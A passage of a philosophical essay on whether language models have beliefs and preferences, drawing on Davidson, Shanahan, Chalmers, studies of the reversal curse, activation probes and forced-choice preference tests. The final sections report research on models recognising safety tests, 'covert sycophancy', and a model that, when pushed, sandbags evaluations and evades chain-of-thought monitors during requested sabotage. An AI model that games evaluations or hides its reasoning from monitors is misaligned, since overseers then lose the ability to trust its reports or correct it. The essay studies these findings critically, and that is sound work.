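Davidson's interpreter also starts from preferences between sentences, but he asks which sentence the speaker would prefer to be true. A rater who picks an accurate answer about a deadly fever wants the answer to be good, but she does not want the fever to be deadly. An interpreter cannot use the formula above to find out what she took the answer to say.

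### Reasons for choices that nobody made

Asking raters for their reasons is an obvious improvement, but people can be badly wrong when they report their reasons. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped some of the choices. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time and confidently explained choices they had not made.

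Wu repeated this with 50 people who compared responses from an AI system. On one trial in five, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked why. Participants failed to detect 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star that mentioned the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

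The swaps were hard to spot because participants saw only one response on the second page and had no personal stake in either. Some of their explanations fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they had not entirely lost track of it. Wu concludes that the preferences used to train language models depend heavily on how developers collect them, which may be true, but the swaps are only indirect evidence for it. In ordinary training, the rater's choice is recorded before anyone could swap it, so the 91 percent is not a rate of wrong labels. It is more direct evidence about the reasons people give for their choices afterwards.

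If the nurse says "because she is the sickest" after the event, she may have made up that explanation afterward. An instruction such as "Always start with the sickest patient" is less exposed to this doubt, because it doesn't claim to explain anything she has done. The same is true of the user's "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", though the user could still be wrong about what she wants, as the man with the email rule perhaps was.

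### When words and conduct disagree

Another experiment that Wu describes gives a reason for a learner not to rely on people's choices alone. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People favored the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason. Their words were a poor guide to what had caused their choices. But a reward function fitted to the choices would assign a higher value to stockings on the right, though presumably none of them valued stockings more for being there. The cause of a choice is not always something the person wants, and people who learned about the effect of position would probably disown it.

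The robot can use the two likelihoods to weigh what the nurse says against what she does, so neither should always override the other. Her sentence favored "help the sickest patient" by 30 to 1. Suppose Mr. Ortiz is sicker the next day and the nurse still goes to Ms. Lee first, which is nine times as likely if her goal is to help Ms. Lee. The odds are now 30 to 9, so the robot should still mostly believe what she said. If she does the same on two more days, the odds become 30 to 729, and the robot should conclude that the nurse favors Ms. Lee.

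This calculation treats the three days as separate pieces of evidence. If the nurse relied on the same out-of-date chart each time, they amount to little more than one mistake, and she may have been trying to reach the sickest patient. The robot could find out by asking her which patient she thought was sickest. Words are most useful for learning what people believed when they acted and what they would want in situations that have not come up, while the main uses of demonstrations are to check whether people do what they say and to convey what they can't put into words.

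### What Davidson's argument implies here

Davidson claimed that behavior without speech does not determine fine-grained attitudes, but his claim was about creatures that cannot speak. The nurse can speak, so his argument gives no reason to doubt that she has definite beliefs and desires. If a robot cannot tell whether she wants to help Ms. Lee or the sickest patient, that may be because its designers recorded only her movements.

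Davidson's argument does give those designers a reason to collect words as well as demonstrations, especially if the robot will work in new situations or know things that the nurse does not. It does not imply that demonstrations are useless. They often identify a goal well enough for the task, and Davidson's interpreter also checks a speaker's words against her actions. Nor does the argument imply that people describe their own motives correctly. Davidson needed the nurse's sentences to have meanings and to fit with most of what she believes and does, which is possible even if she is sometimes wrong about why she went over to bed 4.

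## Whether language models meet the conditions for having beliefs

A dog doesn't speak, so people have to guess from its behavior how it thinks of the oak. A language model trained only on text, by contrast, writes fluently about oaks but has never encountered one. It does little besides write, so there is little other behavior to compare with its words. Davidson thought dogs lacked the speech that belief requires, so a language model might seem to meet his condition.

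### Davidson's conditions, judged by the text

Judged by the text they produce, language models do well on several of Davidson's conditions. If a user tells a chat system that the cat went up the oak and asks whether the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, the system will probably answer that this depends on how old the trees are, which Malcolm's dog could not do.

Models also seem to have the large network of related beliefs that holism requires. In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson imagines a computer that can tell us when Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London. He says the computer does not itself know when the flight leaves, because it does not know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He thought engineers could add all this, and in principle anything else that was missing. Training on huge amounts of text has come close to doing so.

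Davidson made the same demand about desires, which models meet less well. He denied that a chess computer wants to win, because ordinary desires compete with one another and weaken when they are repeatedly frustrated. A chat system that has lost fifty games will start the next one just as willingly if nobody gives it a record of them.

Davidson also held that having beliefs requires understanding that a belief can be mistaken. Models often write sentences like "I thought it was an oasis," but these are evidence of that understanding only if the models mean by the words what an English speaker means. Davidson did not think that text alone could show this.

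### What "Turing's Test" asks for

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson's essay "Turing's Test" (1990) simplifies the test so that the interrogator questions only one object and decides whether it thinks.

If the object answers in good English and seems to know a lot about the world, Davidson agrees that thought must be responsible for the answers. But the thought might be the programmer's. She may have understood how words connect with things and given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The machine would then produce meaningful sentences without meaning anything by them.

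Davidson therefore wants the interrogator to see the object and watch how its words depend on events that both of them can observe, as in triangulation. The object needs some kind of body for this, but the material doesn't matter. Davidson says he would not change his mind about Daniel Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips.

Davidson argues that thought requires a history of causal interaction with the world, so even a body is not enough for a machine to think. Engineers could give a machine sensors and a program that makes it print "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. If the machine has never had anything to do with dogs, Davidson sees no reason to think that it means anything by the word. He compares it with a person who has met only "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. When this person first sees a dog and says "That's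 a dog", he is wrong, because his word applies to cogs. He is disposed to say the same things as we are, so the difference in meaning must come from his past.

The example shows only that a speaker's history helps to settle *which* animals he is thinking about. The man who grew up among cogs certainly has thoughts, and Davidson needs the further claim that someone with no such history would have no thoughts. He accepted this even for an exact duplicate of himself, created by lightning striking a rotten log. Ludwig's castaway Robin, who also came into being by chance, makes that hard to believe. But the case for language models having beliefs does not depend on this dispute in the way that Robin's does, because their training gives them a history.

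### Cameras, tools and robots

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, reached a similarly cautious view in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), an essay written shortly after ChatGPT came out. He separates the bare model from the systems that engineers build around it. The bare model takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or part of a word, that might come next. If we ask it which country is south of Rwanda, we are asking which words are likely to follow that question in human writing. "Burundi" is a good answer to both questions, but Shanahan thinks we should not confuse them. A person can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing any facts about stars.

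He mainly argues that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world. A bare model cannot check where Burundi is, but a larger system might be able to, so he considers what engineers could add.

Some language models can also take in pictures. Shanahan worries that a system trained on captioned pictures may write "dog" because it has detected a kennel. This is a good reason to test such systems with pictures of kennels without dogs and dogs without kennels, but a weaker reason to deny that any of them has beliefs, because some will pass.

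A language model can also be given a robot body. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a person might ask a robot to clean up a spill. A language model scores simple actions, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be. A separate part of the system uses the robot's sensors to score how feasible each action is, and the robot takes the action with the best combined score. Shanahan points out that the language model had still learned all its words from text, and that the robot used language for very little. That was true of SayCan, but it is weak evidence of what later robots can do.

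Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says he was writing about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", though many readers took him to be saying that language models merely predict words and so cannot have beliefs. He thinks the word is used primarily in situations like one where somebody asks whether a pot is full, and somebody else walks over, looks in and reports back. A simple chatbot can't do this, but the word needs fewer caveats as a system is given pictures, then web search and the ability to run programs, then a body in a real or simulated place.

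Davidson also allowed that thoughtfulness comes in degrees, but Shanahan's scale concerns what a system can do now. A new robot that can look into the pot passes immediately by Shanahan's standard, whereas Davidson would ask how it came to use the word "pot". If its training included photographs of pots, real pots played a part in how it learned the word. A child who fills and spills pots has a much richer history with them, but Davidson says only that a thought about squid must "somehow" trace back to squid, and he admits that it is unclear what kind of history each kind of thought needs. Training on photographs arguably meets the condition as he states it.

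Software agents may meet this condition more fully, but for fewer kinds of things. Suppose an agent writes that a program fails because of line 12. It changes the line, runs the program again, finds that it still fails and withdraws the claim. This is what the person did with the pot, and a programmer can inspect the same file and watch the same test. If agents like this have beliefs, the clearest cases will probably be beliefs about files rather than dogs.

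### Links inherited from the writers

A model trained only on text may also have a connection to dogs, because people who had seen dogs wrote the text. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen developed this idea in 2023. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, report that Mandelkern and Linzen start from the widely held view that we can refer to Shakespeare without having met him, because we belong to a community whose use of his name goes back to him. Whether a language model can refer to Shakespeare then depends on whether it belongs to our speech community. Ants that happen to trace his name in the sand do not belong to that community.

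Hilary Putnam relied on other speakers in this way to think about elms, but he had seen and touched plenty of trees. A model trained only on text would rely on other speakers for the meanings of all its words. Davidson could therefore say that such reliance works only for speakers who have learned some words through their own contact with things. "Turing's Test" suggests this, since it requires "numerous connections" between a speaker's words and experiences, but it doesn't say how many.

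Lederman and Mahowald raise the different worry that a word can refer to something even if the machine that printed it refers to nothing. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare. Language models might likewise be tools for passing on human writing, a view they call bibliotechnism.

Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald first show how bibliotechnism can explain why these sentences are meaningful. They imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data, and so turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words come from meaningful text and the program reliably preserves the structure of the old sentence. They judge that the same string would not mean anything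 as a whole if a program produced it by picking words at random. Language models resemble the first program more than the second. They turn intelligible text into new intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that a model's words have even this connection to the world. It argues that words need the right intentions behind them to have meaning, that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions, and that deferring to other people's usage is no substitute. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their idea removes one reason for denying that a model has beliefs, namely that nothing connects its words to the world, but it does not establish that the model has any.

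### A name that nobody had used

Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism, then raise a problem for it. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give true facts under the new name. ChatGPT wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used that name for him before, so the model cannot have copied the reference along with the name.

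In the second example, a model draws a new picture with typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. The things named did not exist until the model produced them.

A bibliotechnist has to find human intentions somewhere that would give these names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places.

- The intentions might come from the people whose feedback trained the model. But models without this training also write text that seems meaningful.
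- They might come from the model's makers. A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers meant its numbers to stand for temperatures. But another team could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and its output would seem no less meaningful.
- They might come from the person who wrote the prompt. But a program that strings words together at random could, by chance, produce the same prompt.
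- They might come from readers. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, develop an account on which words can have meaning because of how readers would understand them. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the bibliotechnist's best option, but object that readers would understand letters blown into the sand by the wind equally well.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This would also predict how the model answers further questions about Marion. According to interpretationism, a system has an intention if attributing it explains the system's behavior well, so anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have attitudes. Suppose someone thinks interpretationism is 30 percent likely, and the example raises her confidence that models have attitudes, assuming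 interpretationism is true, from 50 to 90 percent. If her confidence assuming interpretationism is false stays the same, her overall confidence rises by 0.3 × 40, or 12 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald intend the argument to be modest, and they add that rabbits and spiders have beliefs too.

They tried the first task only informally and assumed that models can do the second. Their explanation of the first also needs further checking, because much of what ChatGPT wrote about Marion fits Saint-Just too, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. A researcher could restart the conversation a hundred times from the end of the description and ask who Marion was. If the answer was always Robespierre, that would support the idea that the model had meant him. If it was sometimes Saint-Just, the name probably referred to no one in particular until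 someone asked.

Lederman and Mahowald cite Davidson as an interpretationist, but "Turing's Test" shows that he would want more than a conversation about Robespierre. The picture is a better case by his standard because the user and the model both have it in front of them, and the user can change it and see whether the model's description changes accordingly. Without some such requirement, interpretationism may attribute mental states too readily. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it attributes them to artificial systems that lack them.

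### Looking inside

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They survey the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that models meet key conditions of each. One theory, for example, holds that a state represents dogs if it carries information about dogs. They are more tentative about dispositions to act, and find models' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive.

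Action matters because not every representation is a belief. Someone who merely supposes that the oak is on fire also represents it as burning. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models have representations, but says that beliefs differ from other representations in the standards of correctness that apply to them. Unlike a belief, a supposition isn't a mistake just because it is false.

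In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should try to find these differences inside models. He thinks knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a model in which *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if researchers can identify a whole proposition, the model might believe it, aim at it or merely suppose it. Chalmers would like a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess system, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 0.8 confidence, that a certain move will win.

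Chalmers contrasts this project with Davidson's. Davidson's radical interpreter works only from behavior, but in 1974 David Lewis gave his interpreter all the physical facts about a person. A version of Lewis's task is more realistic for models than for people, because engineers can know nearly everything about a model's computations, while nobody has all the physical facts about a human being.

Davidson doubted that knowing a machine's program would help us interpret it, because he thought the program specifies how the machine handles symbols but not what they stand for. Chalmers partly agrees that what a state represents may depend on the system's surroundings. He suggests giving the interpreter facts about those surroundings as well, or settling for descriptions like "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". The first suggestion answers much of Davidson's objection, which was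 to relying on the program alone.

Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so that a thermostat can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and aim at 70. He does not claim that thought logs would record real beliefs. His later paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes chat systems as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes a claim if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes the claim. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) notes that interpretationists define belief in exactly this way, but that Chalmers is defining a new term and not offering a theory of belief.

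The new term "quasi-belief" is useful for predicting what a chat system will do without first settling what belief is. But Davidson could agree that chat systems, dogs and even heat-seeking missiles have quasi-beliefs and still hold that none of them believes anything.

### Which system would have the beliefs

Language models, unlike dogs or nurses, raise the question of whose behavior we are interpreting, because one network can talk with thousands of people at once, as a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in another. Schmidt (2023), in *You've never talked to a language model*, thinks it is a mistake to suppose there is anyone there to talk to.

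Chalmers considers several candidates, including the network, the hardware that runs it and the thread, which is roughly the series of computing steps linked by a single conversation's memory. He chooses the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports that he compares it to an online shopping cart, which is one lasting thing to the customer even though computers in different places may keep track of it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects this argument. The comparison shows that something can last while moving between machines, but the thread would also have to believe things, and a shopping cart does not.

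Davidson's principle of charity gives a better reason to prefer the thread. A single believer credited with everything the network writes would contradict itself constantly, while one conversation is usually much more consistent. But a user can ask for a dialogue between an astronomer and a man who thinks the earth is flat, and then even one conversation contains two incompatible sets of beliefs. Shanahan describes systems that play a range of characters at once. Charity would then favor treating each character as a separate subject.

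Characters are unusual believers, though. Arthur Conan Doyle could write down what Sherlock Holmes believed without believing it himself, and no real Holmes believed it either. The helpful assistant that most users meet is also a character, but unlike Holmes, it can interact with real people. For example, Congdon mentions Claude's apparent desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists, who could receive them.

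Davidson's conditions therefore seem to pick out different subjects. The network has the long history, since its training connected it, however indirectly, with dogs and pots. But the conversation, or a character in it, has the coherence he required, and the conversation is only as old as its first message. We could combine the two by treating the network as it runs this conversation as the subject. The network's training would then be part of the subject's past, just as a woman's childhood is part of hers when she talks to a stranger. This seems the best answer, although it implies that thousands of believers share one past and disagree about nearly everything.

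### Actors and imitators

A language model learns to continue text written by people who have beliefs, so we would expect it to write as though it had beliefs even if it had none. An actor can similarly shout "There's a fire!" without believing there is one.

One reply is that the same behavior can have more than one correct explanation. We could in principle explain why a woman buys coffee by describing the cells in her body, and it would still be true that she buys it because she wants it. This is a good answer to the objection that a model is only doing arithmetic. It doesn't answer the imitation objection, because pretending and believing are both psychological explanations, and only pretending explains the actor's shout.

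Jacob Andreas (2022) gives the objection more substance in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argues that models sometimes predict text by inferring a partial representation of what its writer believes, wants and intends. A model that continues a flat-earther's essay would then track the writer's beliefs without sharing them. This could explain why its text is coherent and draws fine distinctions even if it has no beliefs of its own. But this kind of imitation, unlike photocopying, requires the model to represent a great deal.

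*Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* goes further and maintains that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". If a model wrote exactly what a believer would in every possible conversation, no conversation could show that it was only imitating a believer. An interpretationist who counted only text as evidence would have to conclude that the model believed what it wrote. Davidson would not, and this is reasonable, because we judge whether the actor thinks there is a fire by watching whether he leaves the theater.

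How a model is trained also matters to whether it has beliefs. Shanahan holds that human feedback only tilts a model toward continuations that people approve of, so the result is still a model of human writing. Chalmers answers a related objection, that models do not value truth, by pointing out that this later training rewards true answers. He also notes that developers now train models further using evaluations of their step-by-step reasoning. When the reward depends on whether a program runs or a sum is right, a model can learn to depart from what people usually write. Where people usually make the same mistake, we would then expect a model that values truth to answer differently from one that imitates people.

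An agent's actions can show whether it believes what it reports, much as the actor's leaving the theater would show that he believed what he shouted. Suppose an agent reports that a backup is corrupt and then restores the files from it anyway, although it has another copy. Its report is then no better a guide to its beliefs than the actor's shout. If it instead uses the other copy, checks that one too and warns the next user about the first, it is treating the report as true. A model that imitated competent engineers might do the same, but to imitate them in everything it did, in situations that no engineer has written about, it would need some internal record of which backup is corrupt, and that record would guide its actions much as a belief does.

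## Testing how finely a language model's beliefs and preferences can be fixed

Researchers can compare an agent's reports with its actions. With a language model, they can also ask the same question thousands of times in different words and record everything that happens inside the network while it answers. These tests do not settle whether models really have beliefs, but they show how precisely anyone could specify any beliefs they have.

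### A mother's name and her son's

In 2023, GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked it about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified them 79 percent of the time. When they gave it each parent it had identified and asked for the child, it got the name right in at least one of ten attempts for only 33 percent of them.

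Berglund and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The model could supply the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time if the training sentences gave the description first, but never if they gave the name first. In the second case, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Yet models could easily reverse a fact in the prompt.

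GPT-4 did well when asked about "Tom Cruise" and badly when asked about "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son", although both refer to the same person. This looks like the substitution argument in a new setting, but GPT-4 had the information that connects the two descriptions and failed to produce it when the question started from the mother. Before Oedipus learns the truth, by contrast, he would deny that Jocasta is his mother however anyone phrased the question. People have trouble similar to GPT-4's when they can define a word but cannot think of it when they hear the definition.

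*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse for any relation that has an inverse, such as *parent of* and *child of*, not just for sentences with "is". In 2024 it still affected models trained on trillions of words. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced it by also training models on text in reverse order, with names left intact.

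Newer models do fairly well, but not perfectly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article. When GPT-5 had to answer without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts from direct questions and 74 percent from reverse ones. When it could reason first, these figures rose to about 95 and 93 percent. The questions were not about celebrities' parents, so comparing these scores with GPT-4's would not show exactly how much models have improved.

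In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that models connect the two names in both directions but fail to recall the answer. This inference is slightly too strong, because a model could answer a reverse question by trying each option in the direction it knows. For example, it could pick out Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son from four names by recalling each man's mother. Reasoning before answering may help with reverse questions for the same reason. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models learn a separate pattern for each direction, and would do so even if both were equally common in their training text. The multiple-choice results do not rule this out.

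On either account, the model has trouble getting from one name to the other, which is different from thinking of one person in two ways. A real case of opacity would require a model that had read about a woman under two names but had never read that both names were hers. If it said that the novelist lived in Leeds and the judge did not, it would be in Oedipus's position. The reversal curse does show that a wrong answer is weak evidence of a missing belief. An interpreter who asked GPT-4 only about Mary Lee Pfeiffer would have concluded that it knew nothing about her connection with Tom Cruise.

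### Evidence from inside the network

Davidson's interpreter must work out which sentences a speaker holds true from outward behavior alone. With a language model, researchers can also search the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for a signal that it holds a sentence true. They often use a probe, a simple program trained to predict some property from the activations. If a probe can learn to tell true sentences from false ones, the activations carry information about truth.

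That information might still not amount to a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria:

- Accuracy: the signal is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the signal respects logic and probability, for example by not marking both a sentence and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: the same signal works for different subjects.
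- Use: the signal affects what the model does.

They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. A signal that tracks what most people say would be accurate about capital cities and reasonably coherent, but wrong about popular misconceptions. Researchers could therefore test the signal on misconceptions, where the truth differs from what most people say, to separate what the model takes to be true from what it expects people to say.

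Accuracy and coherence closely resemble the two parts of Davidson's principle of charity, so researchers who look inside a network must still assume that the model is mostly right and mostly consistent. But they gain evidence that does not depend on the model's output at the time. A good probe could show that a model holds a sentence true even while its output contradicts the sentence or is about something else.

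Chalmers describes an experiment that tested whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers trained a network to play Othello and trained probes to identify the position of each piece from its activations. They then changed the activations for a black piece on one square into those for a white piece, and the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence than a correlation, but it does not fully settle which content to attribute to the network. If a network only ever played black, "a black piece" and "one of my pieces" would fit the same boards and lead to the same moves. Researchers would have to let it play both colors to tell which content fits better.

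Internal evidence can also suggest distinctions that are too fine. In another experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. The editing method also seems more sensitive to words than to concepts, since it treats "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, whereas a bilingual person who learns that cheese is bad for dogs does not have to learn it again in French.

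A probe detects only what researchers have trained it to detect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a more open-ended method. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculate how much a pattern of activity tends to make the model say that word, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. At any moment, this gives them a list of words the model is disposed to say, including words it never says. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

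In some safety tests, the list included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these representations, models sometimes behaved maliciously where they had not before. The representations therefore affected the models' behaviour, and their presence plausibly meant that the models recognised the situation as a test. But the method is better at identifying what a model is thinking about than what it believes about it. The word "fake" alone does not show whether the model took an email, a company or the whole situation to be fake. The method also works mainly for concepts that a single item in the model's vocabulary can express.

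### Preferences from forced choices

To study preferences, researchers often make a model choose between two options, then repeat this with many pairs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did so with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that

P(model picks x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

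where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the parrot about 84 percent of the time.

If a model chose between outcomes by tossing a coin, its preferences would be circular, like Maurice's, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets were circular. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have developed value systems "in a meaningful sense".

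They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent between all outcomes. This is fair if the model has no preference, but it hides that position decided each answer, as it did for the shoppers who favored the stockings on the right.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models and found that several would pick the option in their favored position at least 76 percent of the time if the two options were otherwise equally attractive. When the options were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Leaving out the models with the strongest position biases weakened this only to −0.60. When the options were tasks from various occupations, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could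 easily be chance. The evidence that preferences become more consistent as models improve is therefore good for choices between questions but weak for choices between occupational tasks.

The answers that researchers allow can matter even more than the order. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. When models could also answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference", they gave one of these neutral answers in 48 to 100 percent of comparisons.

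Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of the values with its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in both tasks. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally about the values and the researchers excluded the neutral answers. But when models could also answer neutrally on the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

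A critic could use the first of these figures to argue that the model's words do not match its choices, and a defender could use the second to argue that they do, but both figures depend partly on the test. Neutral answers do not show that a model is confused, since "depends" is often a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. But they suggest that a forced choice can produce a definite ranking where the model had no definite preference.

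### What models say and what they do

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those they reveal by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios were hypothetical, so a model that says what it would do about a runaway trolley is still only stating a preference. The same objection applies to the dilemmas Mahajan and colleagues used.

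In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, models had to start on whatever they chose, even if they picked 160 temperature conversions over 80. Models chose the shorter version more often when a task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, choosing them over otherwise similar questions only about one time in seven on average. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy".

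That name is more specific than the choices justify. Questions with unwelcome answers may also tend to be about failing relationships, or to be ones that nobody could answer well from a few lines. Wang and colleagues adjusted for 14 other features of the questions, but acknowledge that unlabelled features could be responsible. The models themselves supplied the labels, and agreed only moderately on them. The researcher who offered a dog two bowls had the same difficulty knowing how the dog understood the options. Researchers can ask a model why it made a choice, but its explanation could be as unreliable as those of Wu's participants, who confidently explained choices they had never made.

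Wang and colleagues also report other studies that compare what models say with what they do. In 2025, Hua Shen and colleagues found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. In 2026, Huang and colleagues found that different models state almost identical values but often behave differently from what they say. Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by using their preferences as incentives, and found no reliable effect.

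Zhou and Ackerman's experiment resembles a test that the lever-pressing rats passed. A model that wants something and believes that good work will bring it about should work harder. The models did not, so their stated preferences may not have been desires. But the models may instead have doubted that anyone would deliver the reward, or they may already have been doing their best. As with the woman and her umbrella, the behavior alone does not show whether the belief or the desire was missing.

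Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers monitor it for signs of what a model intends. This reasoning gives beliefs and aims in plain sentences, but it may not be reliable evidence of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage that the testers had requested.

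These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that it can do this, not that it tends to. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior than Sol did. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

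The hard part for Davidson's interpreter was finding out what a sentence means, but with a language model it is often finding out whether the model holds the sentence true. Suppose a model fails a test problem and writes, "I can't see how to solve this." The meaning is clear whether or not the model is failing on purpose. To find out whether the sentence is true, researchers could give the model the same problem as part of ordinary work, or look for signs of the solution in its activations.
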